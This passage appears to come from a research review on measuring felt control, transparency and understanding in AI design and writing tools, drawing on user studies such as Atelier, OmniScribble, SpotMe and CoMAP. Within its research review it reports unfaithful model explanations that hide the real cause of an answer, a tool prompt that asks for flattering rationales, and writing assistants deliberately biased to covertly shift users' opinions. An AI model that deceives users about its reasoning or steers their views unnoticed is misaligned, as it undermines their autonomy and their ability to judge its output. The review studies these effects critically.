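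When the researchers instead made the person's finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. Many researchers concluded that binding, the shortening of the perceived interval after a voluntary movement, reflects a feeling of having caused the tone. Coyle and colleagues later used the method to study human-computer interaction. In one experiment, software helped people move a mouse pointer to a target, and binding weakened once the assistance went beyond a mild level. Binding could also weaken when AI takes over part of a design task.

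The evidence that binding measures the same thing as a rating is poor. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (2014), Dewey and Knoblich tested the same people with binding, explicit ratings and a third measure based on how loud self-produced tones seem, and found no reliable correlation between the measures. One explanation is that people have both a low-level sense of acting and a considered judgement about who was responsible, and that these can differ. Another possibility, more damaging to binding as a measure, is that it has little to do with agency. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues found that intervals seemed about as short when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves, so seeing one event cause another may be enough to produce binding.

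Binding also suits few actions in AI design tools. Binding experiments typically use delays well under a second, or a few seconds at most. In *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP*, the median AI response took 3.8 seconds, and one in ten took more than 9.2 seconds. Researchers might use binding to study a slider that changes a colour at once, but it is unlikely to work for a typed request. Even if binding perfectly measured whether the designer felt she had enlarged the date, it would not measure whether she felt in charge of the poster.

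### Controls that do nothing

A rating of control can be reliable without accurately measuring how much control the tool gives. In a classic study of the illusion of control, Ellen Langer (1975) sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each, letting some choose their ticket and handing the others one. When later asked what they would sell the ticket for, those who had chosen wanted an average of $8.67, against $1.96 for the rest, even though choosing had no effect on the chance of winning.

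Carrera and colleagues built a similar illusion into a writing tool. They gave 18 writers one of three interfaces to the same AI: a chat window, a single button with a sparkling quill, or a panel of controls. The panel had menus for tone and style, and sliders from 0 to 100 for "creativity" and "verbosity". None of these settings affected the text, because the researchers had disconnected them so that all three versions would do the same thing.

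One of the six writers who used the panel, an AI consultant, described her sense of control in terms of those settings, saying, "I can make it better by controlling that parameter." She was speaking fairly generally, so she may not have thought she had seen the sliders work. Others with the same panel were less satisfied. A novelist kept trying to get a different tone by changing his own text, and felt that it took many attempts. Another writer found that the AI repeatedly wrote things he would not have written. Two people whose only control was the quill button, which did work, also felt in control because they could choose when to ask for text.

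Generative AI makes this illusion easy to produce. If the poster tool had a dummy slider for contrast, the designer would see within seconds that the picture hadn't changed. But a model gives different text each time, so a person who moves the "creativity" slider will always see a change and can reasonably think the slider caused it. People are therefore least able to judge settings that have vague names and variable results.

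Dummy controls can also directly test control ratings. Researchers can give some participants a working slider and others a disconnected one, then compare the scores. If the scores are the same, the ratings don't reflect whether the slider works. Hsu and colleagues in effect ran this test with their dummy slider, and its ratings could not be distinguished from those for the working one. But neither slider raised the ratings much, which is somewhat reassuring because it means that adding a useless slider is not a dependable way to make people feel in control.

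### A little control goes a long way

People can also value real control far out of proportion to what it lets them do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to predict how well high-school students had done on a standardised test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could rely on a statistical model, which they knew was imperfect, or make their own predictions. If they used the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them slightly.

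In one experiment, about half of the participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could, about 70% chose it, and the proportion was nearly the same whether they could adjust forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentile points. More people therefore chose the model even when the adjustment allowed was too small to matter much, since the model's typical error was many times larger than two points.

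Participants who could adjust the forecasts also earned more, because the model predicted better than they did and they relied on it more. Designers of AI tools could use this result to encourage people to accept good advice, but it would work equally well for bad advice. If the poster tool let the designer move each suggested element by up to five millimetres, she might accept more of its layouts and feel better about them, even though the tool would still have decided almost everything. This example extrapolates to design from experiments that measured people's choices and satisfaction with forecasts. Layouts also differ from forecasts in that a small change can matter, such as moving a date five millimetres to keep it clear of the trim line.

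### Why the feeling still matters

Feeling in control is arguably valuable whether or not a user's rating matches what the tool allows. Wang and Pushkarna cite research linking a sense of agency to well-being. Self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. People who feel controlled by a tool may lose interest in the work, even if the tool carries out every command.

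Felt control is also connected with ownership. A writer interviewed by Carrera and colleagues described a 1950s pancake mix that needed only water. People felt that using it was cheating, he said, so the makers told them to add an egg, which the recipe didn't need but which made the pancakes feel homemade. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found that people who had assembled a plain storage box by following instructions, without making any design decisions, offered about 60% more for it than people who received one ready-made.

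These are good reasons to ask people how much control they feel, and to treat a low rating as a problem even when every button works. But they don't make a high rating evidence of human oversight. The egg and the storage box show that people may need very little influence over something to feel that it is theirs, and that feeling isn't enough for them to notice an AI's mistakes.

Not everyone wants as much control as possible. Two of the novelists in the same study said they write partly to surprise themselves, and one of them wanted the AI to offer something he liked without having to explain his intentions. A designer who works this way might give a tool a 3 for control and still enjoy it because she can't predict what it will do.

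## Ratings and tests of transparency

A designer who enjoys being surprised by an AI tool may still want to see what it has done to her poster. When the tool proposes a larger date, it can show her what it will change, what it has changed, the steps it took, and why. It can do some of these well and others badly. A preview shows the larger date in place but doesn't explain it. A note such as "enlarged for legibility" gives a reason, but the designer could read it and still miss that the tool had also moved the headline.

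### What the questionnaires cover

The statements in the table below come from four studies. The AI Chains experiment, *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP*, and the study of Reflexa by Wang and colleagues were discussed earlier. The fourth, *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), presents SpotMe, an assistant that watches people explore a public data dashboard and decides when to help.

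| Tool | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chains | "The system is transparent about how it arrives at its final result" | Steps |
| CoMAP | Can understand the basis or source of the AI's content | Reasons, or where the content came from |
| CoMAP | Can understand the tool's working process and logic | Steps and reasons |
| CoMAP | "The tool explains its reasoning behind the content it produces" | Reasons |
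| Reflexa | Can recognise the AI's thinking and reasoning processes | Steps and reasons |
| Reflexa | "I can understand the logic behind AI's responses" | Reasons |
| SpotMe | The tool's rationales helped explain why it intervened | Reasons |
| SpotMe | Understood how changing the tool's allowed initiative would affect it | Future behaviour |

None of these statements covers what the AI has already changed. This is a serious gap, because a designer can't object to a change she hasn't noticed.

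CoMAP's results show how a single score can mix different kinds of transparency. The 30 educators rated CoMAP's transparency 5.42 out of 7 on average, against 4.45 for a chat assistant with a separate document. One explained her trust by saying, "I could always see what the AI did and could easily undo it." She was describing completed changes, which the three items in the rating don't cover. When a teacher asks CoMAP to refine a card, it displays the old and new text side by side, but its prompt requests only a new title, text and category, not a reason. The chat, by contrast, has to explain the intent of each step. Teachers who mostly refined cards would therefore be rating something different from those who mostly chatted, and the average of the three items (whose alpha was a modest 0.68) would hide this difference.

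In the AI Chains experiment, the version with visible steps scored 5.4 out of 7 for transparency, significantly higher than the single text box. The visible steps showed people the order of the model's runs and the full text of each request, but revealed no more than the text box did about why the model wrote a particular sentence.

Reflexa scored 14.5 for transparency and its comparison version scored 10.8, on the same two-item scale of uncertain length that Wang and colleagues used for control. Reflexa's model writes a short rationale with its code. When an artist merges two versions of a sketch, the system instructs the model to write a rationale "praising the combination and explaining integration". Such a rationale could make an artist feel that she understands the AI's logic, and so raise the transparency rating, even if it is inaccurate.

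### SpotMe's high ratings and unanswered questions

Every 15 seconds, SpotMe analyzes the last 30 seconds of a person's screen activity, speech, clicks and typing, then stays silent, offers help or helps directly. For example, if someone reads a 35% bar aloud as 70%, it can correct them. An "Audit" panel lists what SpotMe sensed, how it interpreted the situation, what help it considered and why it acted or held back. The panel also includes selected cases where SpotMe stayed silent, a partial exception to the rule that people never see the suggestions a tool decided against.

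Sixteen people used SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes. Three of them at first mistook its silences for lag or thought it was waiting for a question. After reading the Audit, they described silence as a decision by SpotMe.

All 16 participants gave at least 5 out of 7 to the statement that SpotMe's explanations helped them understand why it intervened, and the average was 6.50. Yet five of them questioned how SpotMe drew conclusions from what it detected. After reading that SpotMe had interpreted their behaviour as possible confusion, one participant asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether it had timed their clicks or detected erratic cursor movement.

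An explanation can help a great deal and still leave out a step, so these answers are consistent. The high average would not have revealed the missing step, which the researchers found only because they had people talk through the entries. Users of the image editor Atelier also had limited insight into why it proposed particular controls. The SpotMe ratings are further limited because there was no comparison version, and the researchers had introduced the panel themselves and asked people to reflect on it. Khan and colleagues describe the Audit as an account written for users, which is different from a trace of the model's internal reasoning.

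### A mock-up compared with memories

*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. In the study, 19 people rated the recommender systems they use in daily life, such as those that choose videos, news or products, and then explored a mock-up of a video feed with new settings. Sliders set how much weight the system should give to five kinds of data, including search history and demographics. An icon on each post showed which kind of data had contributed most to it. Other settings mixed in random content or posts that challenged the person's usual views.

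On five-point scales, the average transparency rating rose from 2.95 for participants' usual systems to 4.63 for the mock-up, and the average control rating rose from 2.77 to 4.51. The reported test statistics imply that all 19 people rated the mock-up more transparent. For control, 18 rated it higher and one gave both the same score.

Such agreement is good evidence that people liked the idea. It says much less about whether the features made a recommender easier to understand, because the comparison favoured the mock-up in several ways:

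- The baseline was a general impression of every recommender a person used, built up over years of irrelevant posts and unexplained adverts.
- The mock-up ran no algorithm, so its sliders could not fail to work and its icons could not be wrong.
- Researchers introduced the new features and answered questions about them. Few participants had explored the settings in their own apps, and one didn't know they existed, so a guided tour of those settings might have raised the ratings too.
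- Before the tour, the facilitator had gone over each person's earlier ratings with them, which made it obvious what the new features were meant to improve.

Wu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that participants were responding to imagined use, and that the shifts may not carry over to real behaviour. Two participants suggested that knowing the features existed increased their trust, whether or not they used them or were sure of their effects.

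The study is more useful for learning what people want to know and how they react to being told. One feature, a diary linking people's actions to changes in their recommendations, made five participants feel watched. Five complained that they could read the entries but not act on them. To find out whether the features improve understanding, researchers would need to compare a working feed with and without them, using a test that has right and wrong answers.

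### Three tests of understanding

The most direct test of transparency is to ask a designer what a button or slider will do before she uses it, then compare her answer with the result. Generative AI can produce different results from the same request, so the score should allow for some wrong predictions even from a designer who understands the tool perfectly.

Suppose the researcher runs the request "make the date easier to find" many times. The tool enlarges the date in 70% of runs and otherwise brightens it, moves it or puts a box around it. Someone guessing at random among these four outcomes would be right 25% of the time, and nobody could reliably do better than 70%. If other requests are about equally predictable, an adjusted score is

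(share correct − share expected from guessing) / (best achievable share − share expected from guessing).

A designer who is right 55% of the time scores (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.67, or two-thirds of the way from guessing to the best possible result.

SpotMe's study came close to testing whether participants understood its controls. Participants predicted what the controls would do, then changed one setting for what SpotMe could perceive and one for how far it could act, and watched the effect. All 16 rated their understanding of the controls over how far it could act at least 5 out of 7. Khan and colleagues analysed the sessions for themes, but also scoring the predictions would have shown whether participants who said they understood the controls really did.

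In a second test, the designer identifies what changed. After she applies a suggestion, the researcher hides the poster and asks her to tick the elements the AI altered on a list. The list must include unaltered elements, or she could get full marks by ticking everything. This test measures what the questionnaires miss, and it suits design tools well because the software can record exactly which elements it changed.

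A designer's explanation of why a suggestion appeared is harder to score. The poster tool described earlier enlarges every date, but its note gives "smallest text on the page" as the reason. A designer who repeats that reason has remembered the note but is wrong about the tool. Researchers can avoid giving her credit by asking whether the tool would still enlarge the date if the sponsor's name were smaller. Anyone who believes the note will say no, although the tool would still enlarge it.

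Language models sometimes give false explanations of this kind. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict what a model would do in new and altered cases, with and without explanations, and to rate the explanations' quality. The ratings did not indicate which explanations helped people predict better. But in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues found that results from tasks in which people predicted an AI's answers did not carry over to tasks in which they made decisions with its help, so a designer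 who can predict what a tool will do may still judge poorly when to use it.

### Empty explanations and overrated understanding

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people accept empty reasons. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. People seem to examine reasons more closely when the request is more of an imposition. If the same holds for design tools, an empty explanation would work best on small changes, which make up much of what such tools suggest.

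Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

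The closest recent counterpart with generative AI is *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). Participants asked a commercial chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random and didn't support the answer. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people may have checked because they were already suspicious.

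People also overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, after finding that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices once they had tried to explain step by step how the devices worked. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same pattern with explanations of AI decisions. People without technical training studied how much each factor had raised or lowered a model's predictions, and felt less sure that they understood the model after the researchers tested them.

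In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to charts of an AI's decisions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of trust by 0.26. These increases could reflect better understanding or only the illusion of it. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that trust in AI answers based on retrieved documents did not always match the answers' quality. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct after reading different types of explanation. The type affected how often people were misled, so some of these errors seem avoidable.

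But explanations can also improve confidence and accuracy. *LLM4Trust* (2026) had 20 volunteers answer 12 questions about whether one party should trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 29% and reported confidence by 25%. The higher confidence was justified, at least on average, but the researchers could tell only because they had scored the answers.

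A design study could check in a few minutes whether designers overrate their understanding of a tool. Each designer rates how well she understands the tool's suggestions, explains or predicts several of them, and then rates her understanding again. If she gets three out of eight right and lowers her rating from 6 to 4, a study that collected only the first rating would have reported that the tool was transparent.

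### Who opens the explanation?

Event logs can record whether people open explanations, preview suggestions or compare the design before and after a change. Nkoom proposes an "explanation engagement rate", the share of explanations that people read, expand or interact with. If the poster designer opened the notes for two of her 20 suggestions, her rate would be 10%. Nkoom regards low engagement combined with high acceptance as the most reliable quantitative sign that people trust an AI without checking it, but does not test this idea.

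A 10% rate could mean that the designer doesn't care why the tool suggests things, or that she doesn't need an explanation. A preview of a larger date is self-explanatory, and a good preview should make people less likely to open the note beside it. Some of Łajewska and Balog's participants ignored explanations because they trusted their own knowledge. In the recommender study, some participants ignored the settings in their usual apps because they couldn't find them, and others because they didn't expect them to help.

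Heavy use is also hard to interpret. As with undo in EchoLadder, people may compare versions often because the changes are hard to see. When a tool always displays its plans, as the slide editor ECHO does, the log doesn't show whether anyone read them.

An experiment could show whether designers leave explanations unopened because they are indifferent or because the suggestions are already clear. Researchers would put the explanation behind a link for a random half of the suggestions and display it openly for the rest. They would then test what the designers understood about each suggestion.

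| Correct answers, explanation behind a link | Correct answers, explanation displayed | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | The interface was already clear |
| 45% | 80% | People were missing something they needed |
| 45% | 46% | People ignored the explanation, or it didn't help |

If few people opened the link, the engagement rate would be equally low in all three cases.

Which explanations people open is also informative. If the two explanations the designer opened were for a colour change she hadn't expected and a shift she could barely see, she was probably using explanations selectively and well.

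### AI decisions that people can inspect and repair

A tool can also make its decisions visible without explaining them in words. OmniScribble, the sketch-animation tool by Trinh and colleagues, does this by pausing twice before it produces an animation. Suppose the author has drawn a bird on a branch and wants the bird to fly away. The AI first decides which pen strokes belong to the bird and which to the branch, and colours each object differently on the drawing. After the author has approved or corrected the grouping, the AI proposes a path for each object and draws it over the sketch, with points the author can drag. At each pause, the tool also shows a summary of how the AI interpreted the request.

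This kind of transparency is harder to fake than a written reason, which can sound convincing and be false. If the AI has assigned part of the branch to the bird, that part is visibly the wrong colour, and the author can fix the error before it affects the animation.

In the tool's study, eight people worked both with the AI and by hand. When working by hand, they made the groupings and paths themselves, and the same software rendered the result. The AI cut the median time from 233 seconds to 72, and all eight people were faster with it. Median workload fell from 15.1 to 5.2 on a 100-point scale. The median rating for control was 6.0 out of 7 with the AI and 5.5 without it. Four people felt more in control with the AI, three felt the same and one felt less.

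People accepted 15 of the 16 groupings immediately, but only 12 of the 16 sets of paths. The path stage took a median of 37 seconds when they accepted the paths immediately, compared with 93 seconds when they repaired or regenerated them. The 37 seconds seem to include waiting for the AI, so they can't be taken as a measure of careful inspection.

The study supports the claim that people can hand over much of the work and still feel in control. It doesn't establish that the pauses were the reason because, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge, they had no version in which the AI produced the whole animation in one go. The feeling of control may have come from being able to inspect each decision, or from proposals that were usually good. The questionnaire also had no item on transparency, so it is unclear whether people thought they understood the AI better.

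The interviews hint that users can see an AI's decision without understanding its consequences. Some participants accepted slightly flawed paths because they expected the rendering to smooth them out. As Trinh and colleagues describe it, the renderer smooths the movement of individual strokes but keeps each object on the approved path, so these participants may have misjudged the result even though they could see the path. A researcher could have tested this by pointing to a kink in the path and asking whether it would appear in the animation.

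## When logs and ratings disagree, and what both miss

Users of OmniScribble, the sketch-animation tool, accepted most of the AI's proposals unchanged, and half of them felt more in control with the AI than without it. Users of the image editor Atelier constantly reworked the AI's proposals but tended to feel less in control. These results suggest that frequent editing is not a reliable sign that users feel in control.

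### Two photographs, two versions of Atelier

Amin and colleagues designed Atelier so that the AI proposes controls for editing a photograph instead of delivering a finished edit. If someone types "make the leaves pop", a language model picks suitable adjustments from a fixed list, and a second request to the model sets their starting values. The person then sees small panels with sliders named after the intended effect, such as "Leaf contrast". Moving that slider changes contrast, whites and blacks together, and the person can also open the panel to change each setting separately.

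Twelve image-editing practitioners, half of them professionals, edited one photograph with these panels and another without them. The version without the panels kept the same canvas, the conventional controls, and AI features common in photo editors, such as selecting an object with a click. The photograph of a boat was too dark and cold, and the one of a fairground sign was too bright and warm. Participants had 20 minutes for each. They first corrected the fault, then adjusted the boat or sign without changing its background, and finally gave the picture a look of their own choosing.

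| Average | With AI panels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Settings changed by hand, per minute | 26.15 | 10.98 |
| Settings changed by the AI, per minute | 8.77 | 0.49 |
| Felt in control of the editing, out of 7 | 5.25 | 5.83 |
| Could predict what each control would do, out of 7 | 4.42 | 4.75 |
| Easy to undo or adjust an unwanted change, out of 7 | 5.17 | 6.00 |
| Final image reflected own intentions, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.83 |

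Participants accepted a mean of 35% of the AI's proposals without modification (the median was 23%). They also refined settings in about 18 bursts per session, with seven or eight changes in each. By these measures they were in control, but they rated their control 0.58 points lower with the AI panels, a statistically significant difference (p = .046). When asked to compare the versions directly, six felt more in control without the panels, three with them, and three saw no difference. Even so, 11 preferred the AI version overall and the twelfth had no preference.

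Individual participants showed the conflict between logs and ratings, so it isn't just a product of averaging. The test statistic for manual edits implies that 11 of the 12 participants edited at a higher rate with the AI panels, so at least five of the six who felt more in control without the panels did so. At least five of those six also preferred the AI version.

### Why felt control fell

Amin and colleagues suggest that participants had plenty of control over adjusting the AI's proposals but less over how it formed them. The AI interpreted the request, chose which settings to offer and set their starting values. Several interviews fit this explanation. One participant felt that the suggestions influenced where an edit went, since people tend to use whatever is already on the screen. A professional retoucher got "a little hooked" on the AI's suggestions and felt he had used his brain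 less. An art director wanted the option to turn the AI off completely, because even a brief glimpse of its idea could influence his own.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Participants asked for three-quarters of the AI's panels (4.5 per session, compared with 1.5 that the AI offered without a specific request), so they usually set the general direction themselves. The questionnaire also had no item on framing.

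Authorship followed a different pattern from control. Seven participants felt that both images were equally their own work, four felt more like the author without the AI panels, and one felt more like the author with them. In a clear failure of control, a graphic designer asked for a grass background and got a Swedish lake. The designer was delighted, and saw the decision to keep the lake as the act of authorship. This supports Amin and colleagues' advice to measure execution, framing and authorship separately.

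Participants often could not tell why Atelier had proposed a particular control or value, which may also have lowered the ratings. The questionnaire included an item on whether they understood why the system made its suggestions, but the paper reports no result for it. It would have been useful to know whether the participants who understood least also felt least in control.

People may also have edited more because they had more to repair. One participant tried to turn the boat green and failed. Another pushed the sliders to their limits and still found the effect too weak. The rating for how easily people could undo or adjust a change fell by 0.83 points, more than the rating for control, although this difference narrowly missed significance. But if people had spent most of their sessions on repairs, they should have reported more effort and frustration. Average scores for both were slightly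 lower with the AI panels, and scores for exploration were significantly higher. Repair probably explains some people's ratings better than it explains the average.

Part of the rise in editing may come from how edits were counted. Amin and colleagues counted changes to individual settings. If moving "Leaf contrast" was logged as separate changes to contrast, whites and blacks, one adjustment would count as three edits. Measuring the share of setting changes that people made by hand would make the logs agree with the ratings. That share was 96% without the AI panels but only 75% with them, because the AI was making changes too.

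People may also have expected more from the sliders. Carrera and colleagues found that an interface that looks like a tool changes where writers expect to have control. Practitioners used to contrast sliders in other software may feel a loss of control when a similar-looking slider doesn't go as far.

Finally, 12 people may be too few to measure the drop in control reliably. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.16 points, so the true drop could be negligible. Control was also one of five related items, and the researchers did not adjust for testing more than one. If the items were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 23%. The direct comparison is even weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time by chance. Although the drop is uncertain, the study found no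 sign that a large increase in editing made people feel more in control.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations by varying who chooses the settings and who sets their starting values. If users felt less in control whenever the AI chose the settings, even with every slider starting at neutral, framing would be the likely cause. If their sense of control recovered when the tool added an accurate reason for each panel, the cause would be that the reasons had been unclear.

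### Four combinations of editing and felt control

The same problem arises in other tools, because any combination of how much users edit and how much control they feel has more than one plausible explanation. The table shows this for the poster designer.

| Editing | Felt control | Rival explanations | Data that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | She is steering the poster towards her own goals, or she is using sliders that make little difference | Goals she wrote down beforehand; a comparison with disconnected sliders |
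| High | Low | She is repairing poor suggestions, or the suggestions are sound but address problems she did not choose | Faults found by independent designers; a version that lets her choose what the AI works on |
| Low | High | The suggestions suit her, or she has not checked them | A test of whether she knows what changed; deliberately flawed suggestions |
| Low | Low | She has given up on the tool, or cannot work out how to change its results | Failed attempts to edit; work she finished in another program |

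At least five of Atelier's 12 users fit the second row when working with the AI panels is compared with working without them. OmniScribble's overall results are closer to the third row, since people changed few of its proposals and the median control rating was slightly higher with the AI. The last row is the easiest to overlook because many logs record only successful changes. If a designer clicks on a locked headline five times and gives up, the log may have no record of it.

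As with undo, how much editing counts as a lot depends on how many suggestions were poor. A fairer measure would be the share of known faults the designer corrected, with her other edits counted separately.

### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers who analyse logs and ratings together should link each person's rating to that person's log. They also need to separate differences between people from changes within one person. In this invented example, three designers each use the poster tool twice.

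| Designer | Edits, first poster | Control rating | Edits, second poster | Control rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Ben | 30 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Chloe | 50 | 6 | 60 | 5 |

Each designer felt less in control of the poster that needed more editing, even though editing and felt control correlate positively (0.66) across all six posters. On its own, that correlation would seem to support the idea that editing gives people control. Both patterns could be real. Chloe may be a confident designer who always edits heavily and usually feels in charge, while poor suggestions may make everyone edit more and feel less in control.

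A suitable model estimates the two effects separately:

rating = *a* + *b*₁ × (edits − the person's average) + *b*₂ × (the person's average)

In the example, *b*₁ is −0.1 and *b*₂ is +0.05. When a designer makes ten more edits than usual, their rating is one point lower, but a designer who averages ten more edits than a colleague gives ratings half a point higher. Real data would never fit this neatly, so researchers would add terms for random variation between people and between sessions. They would also need far more than three designers, preferably with several sessions each.

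Atelier's participants had only two sessions each, but that is enough for a simpler check. Researchers can calculate how much each person's editing and felt control changed between the two versions, then see whether the people whose editing rose most also had the largest drops in felt control. A strong relationship would support the explanation that repair, or some other burden of editing, reduced felt control. If felt control fell about equally regardless of how much more people edited, the cause would more likely be something everyone experienced, such as the AI's choice of settings.

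Averages can also hide differences between users. Atelier's mean acceptance rate was 35%, but at least a quarter of participants accepted no proposals unmodified. With the AI panels, average mental demand fell from 3.42 to 2.67 out of 7, but it fell sharply among intermediate editors (4.50 to 2.50) and rose slightly among professionals (2.33 to 2.83). Each group had only six people and there were many such comparisons, so this difference is only a reason to investigate further. Still, it shows how a tool could make work easier for one group and harder for another, yet appear from the average to help everyone slightly.

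Some ratings vary too little to explain differences in the logs. In *Human or machine?* (2026), a study of 60 people who correct draft translations, 93% agreed that they check a text more carefully if they believe AI produced it, and nobody disagreed. Such uniform answers can hardly explain why some people edited much more than others.

The relationship between the share of AI text and ownership ratings can also reverse from one comparison to another, so no fixed formula could convert one into the other. In the writing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the share of AI text rose and ownership fell when people moved from unaided to assisted writing, but both were higher when the suggestions matched their style.

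### Opinions that shift unnoticed

Even when the log and the ratings both show that the user is in control, the AI may have influenced the user in ways that neither measure records. The best evidence of this comes from studies of writing assistants that researchers deliberately biased.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, a language model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

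These people did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote opinions closer to the assistant's. About one in four people accepted nothing, while for one in ten the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the post. Few noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

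Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, published a follow-up with 2,582 participants in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information alone does not explain the effect.

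The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggested words. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because users chose whether to accept anything. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept less from an assistant they disagree with, so those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position than average, which would make a shift towards it harder to detect. Suggestions may therefore have influenced a user even when the acceptance rate is 0%.

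In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before the writing task to track how each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, the opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of people writing alone did not shift. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

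These experiments all used assistants deliberately set up to argue one side, and they measured only short-term effects. Ordinary assistants may shift opinions less, and design suggestions rarely express political views. The finding that suggestions change what people work on is more relevant to design.

*Reactive Writers* examines this with 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and 19 new interviews. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, the odds of the topic appearing in the post were about four times as high. Counting only text that people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. This correlation alone doesn't show that suggestions influenced topics, since someone who has started writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the 2023 experiment assigned the assistants at random, and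 the critical one led people to write more about addiction and bullying, while the favourable one led them to write more about global connections. People with either assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

In the interviews, writers felt fully in control because they could always reject or change a suggestion. One denied any influence because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Others argued against suggestions they disliked, so the AI had still chosen the topic. Writers who edited an accepted sentence often kept its main idea. One removed the word "overall" from a claim that social media is good for society, which made the claim more cautious but kept it in the text. In an event log, all of these actions would look like signs of independence.

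People may prefer text that misrepresents them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study with 2,939 writers, found that AI help made writers seem more opinionated, more competent and more demographically privileged to readers. Writers objected to many of these distortions, but even when they knew about them, they preferred the AI-assisted text. The researchers could reduce the distortions writers objected to, but doing so lowered users' acceptance of the text. A company that judged its assistant by acceptance would therefore have chosen the more distorting version.

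### Fixation on examples

A related problem for designers is design fixation, the tendency to reproduce features of an example even when trying to avoid them. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Students who had seen an example with those features were more likely to include them anyway.

The evidence so far suggests that generative AI increases fixation, though it could reduce it by supplying many new examples. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) had 60 people sketch ideas after seeing an example design, some of them with help from an AI image generator. Those who used the generator stayed closer to the example and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people working without support. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* discusses this experiment and adds that people may also transfer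 their fixation from the original example to the AI's images.

The experiment tested one task with the image generators of the time, and current generators follow instructions much better. This may not help people move beyond familiar ideas, because those who ask for variations on a familiar idea will get images that match their request more closely. But it could also make it easier to request something different, so the experiment needs to be repeated with current tools.

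How creative users feel is a poor guide to whether they have fixated. Eight of Atelier's 12 users said the AI version helped them explore ideas or be more creative, and none said this of the other version. The AI introduced people to new techniques. One user learned that adding orange to water makes it look more naturally blue, and doubted he would have worked that out alone. But Amin and colleagues did not measure how varied the finished images were, so the images may have become more alike even if every user discovered something new.

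*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that when large numbers of designers use the same model, they in effect share one set of examples, the model's training data. One proposed remedy is to have the model answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, though some personas work better than others. Another is to show designers AI-made variants of a successful design that keep its composition and motifs but change its visual style, so that they learn why the design works instead of copying how it looks.

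### Free choice within a chosen range

These findings help explain how a designer can accept, edit and undo freely while the AI still determines much of the result. Suppose the poster has four weaknesses, which she would rank as follows if she thought of them all:

1. The photograph is dull.
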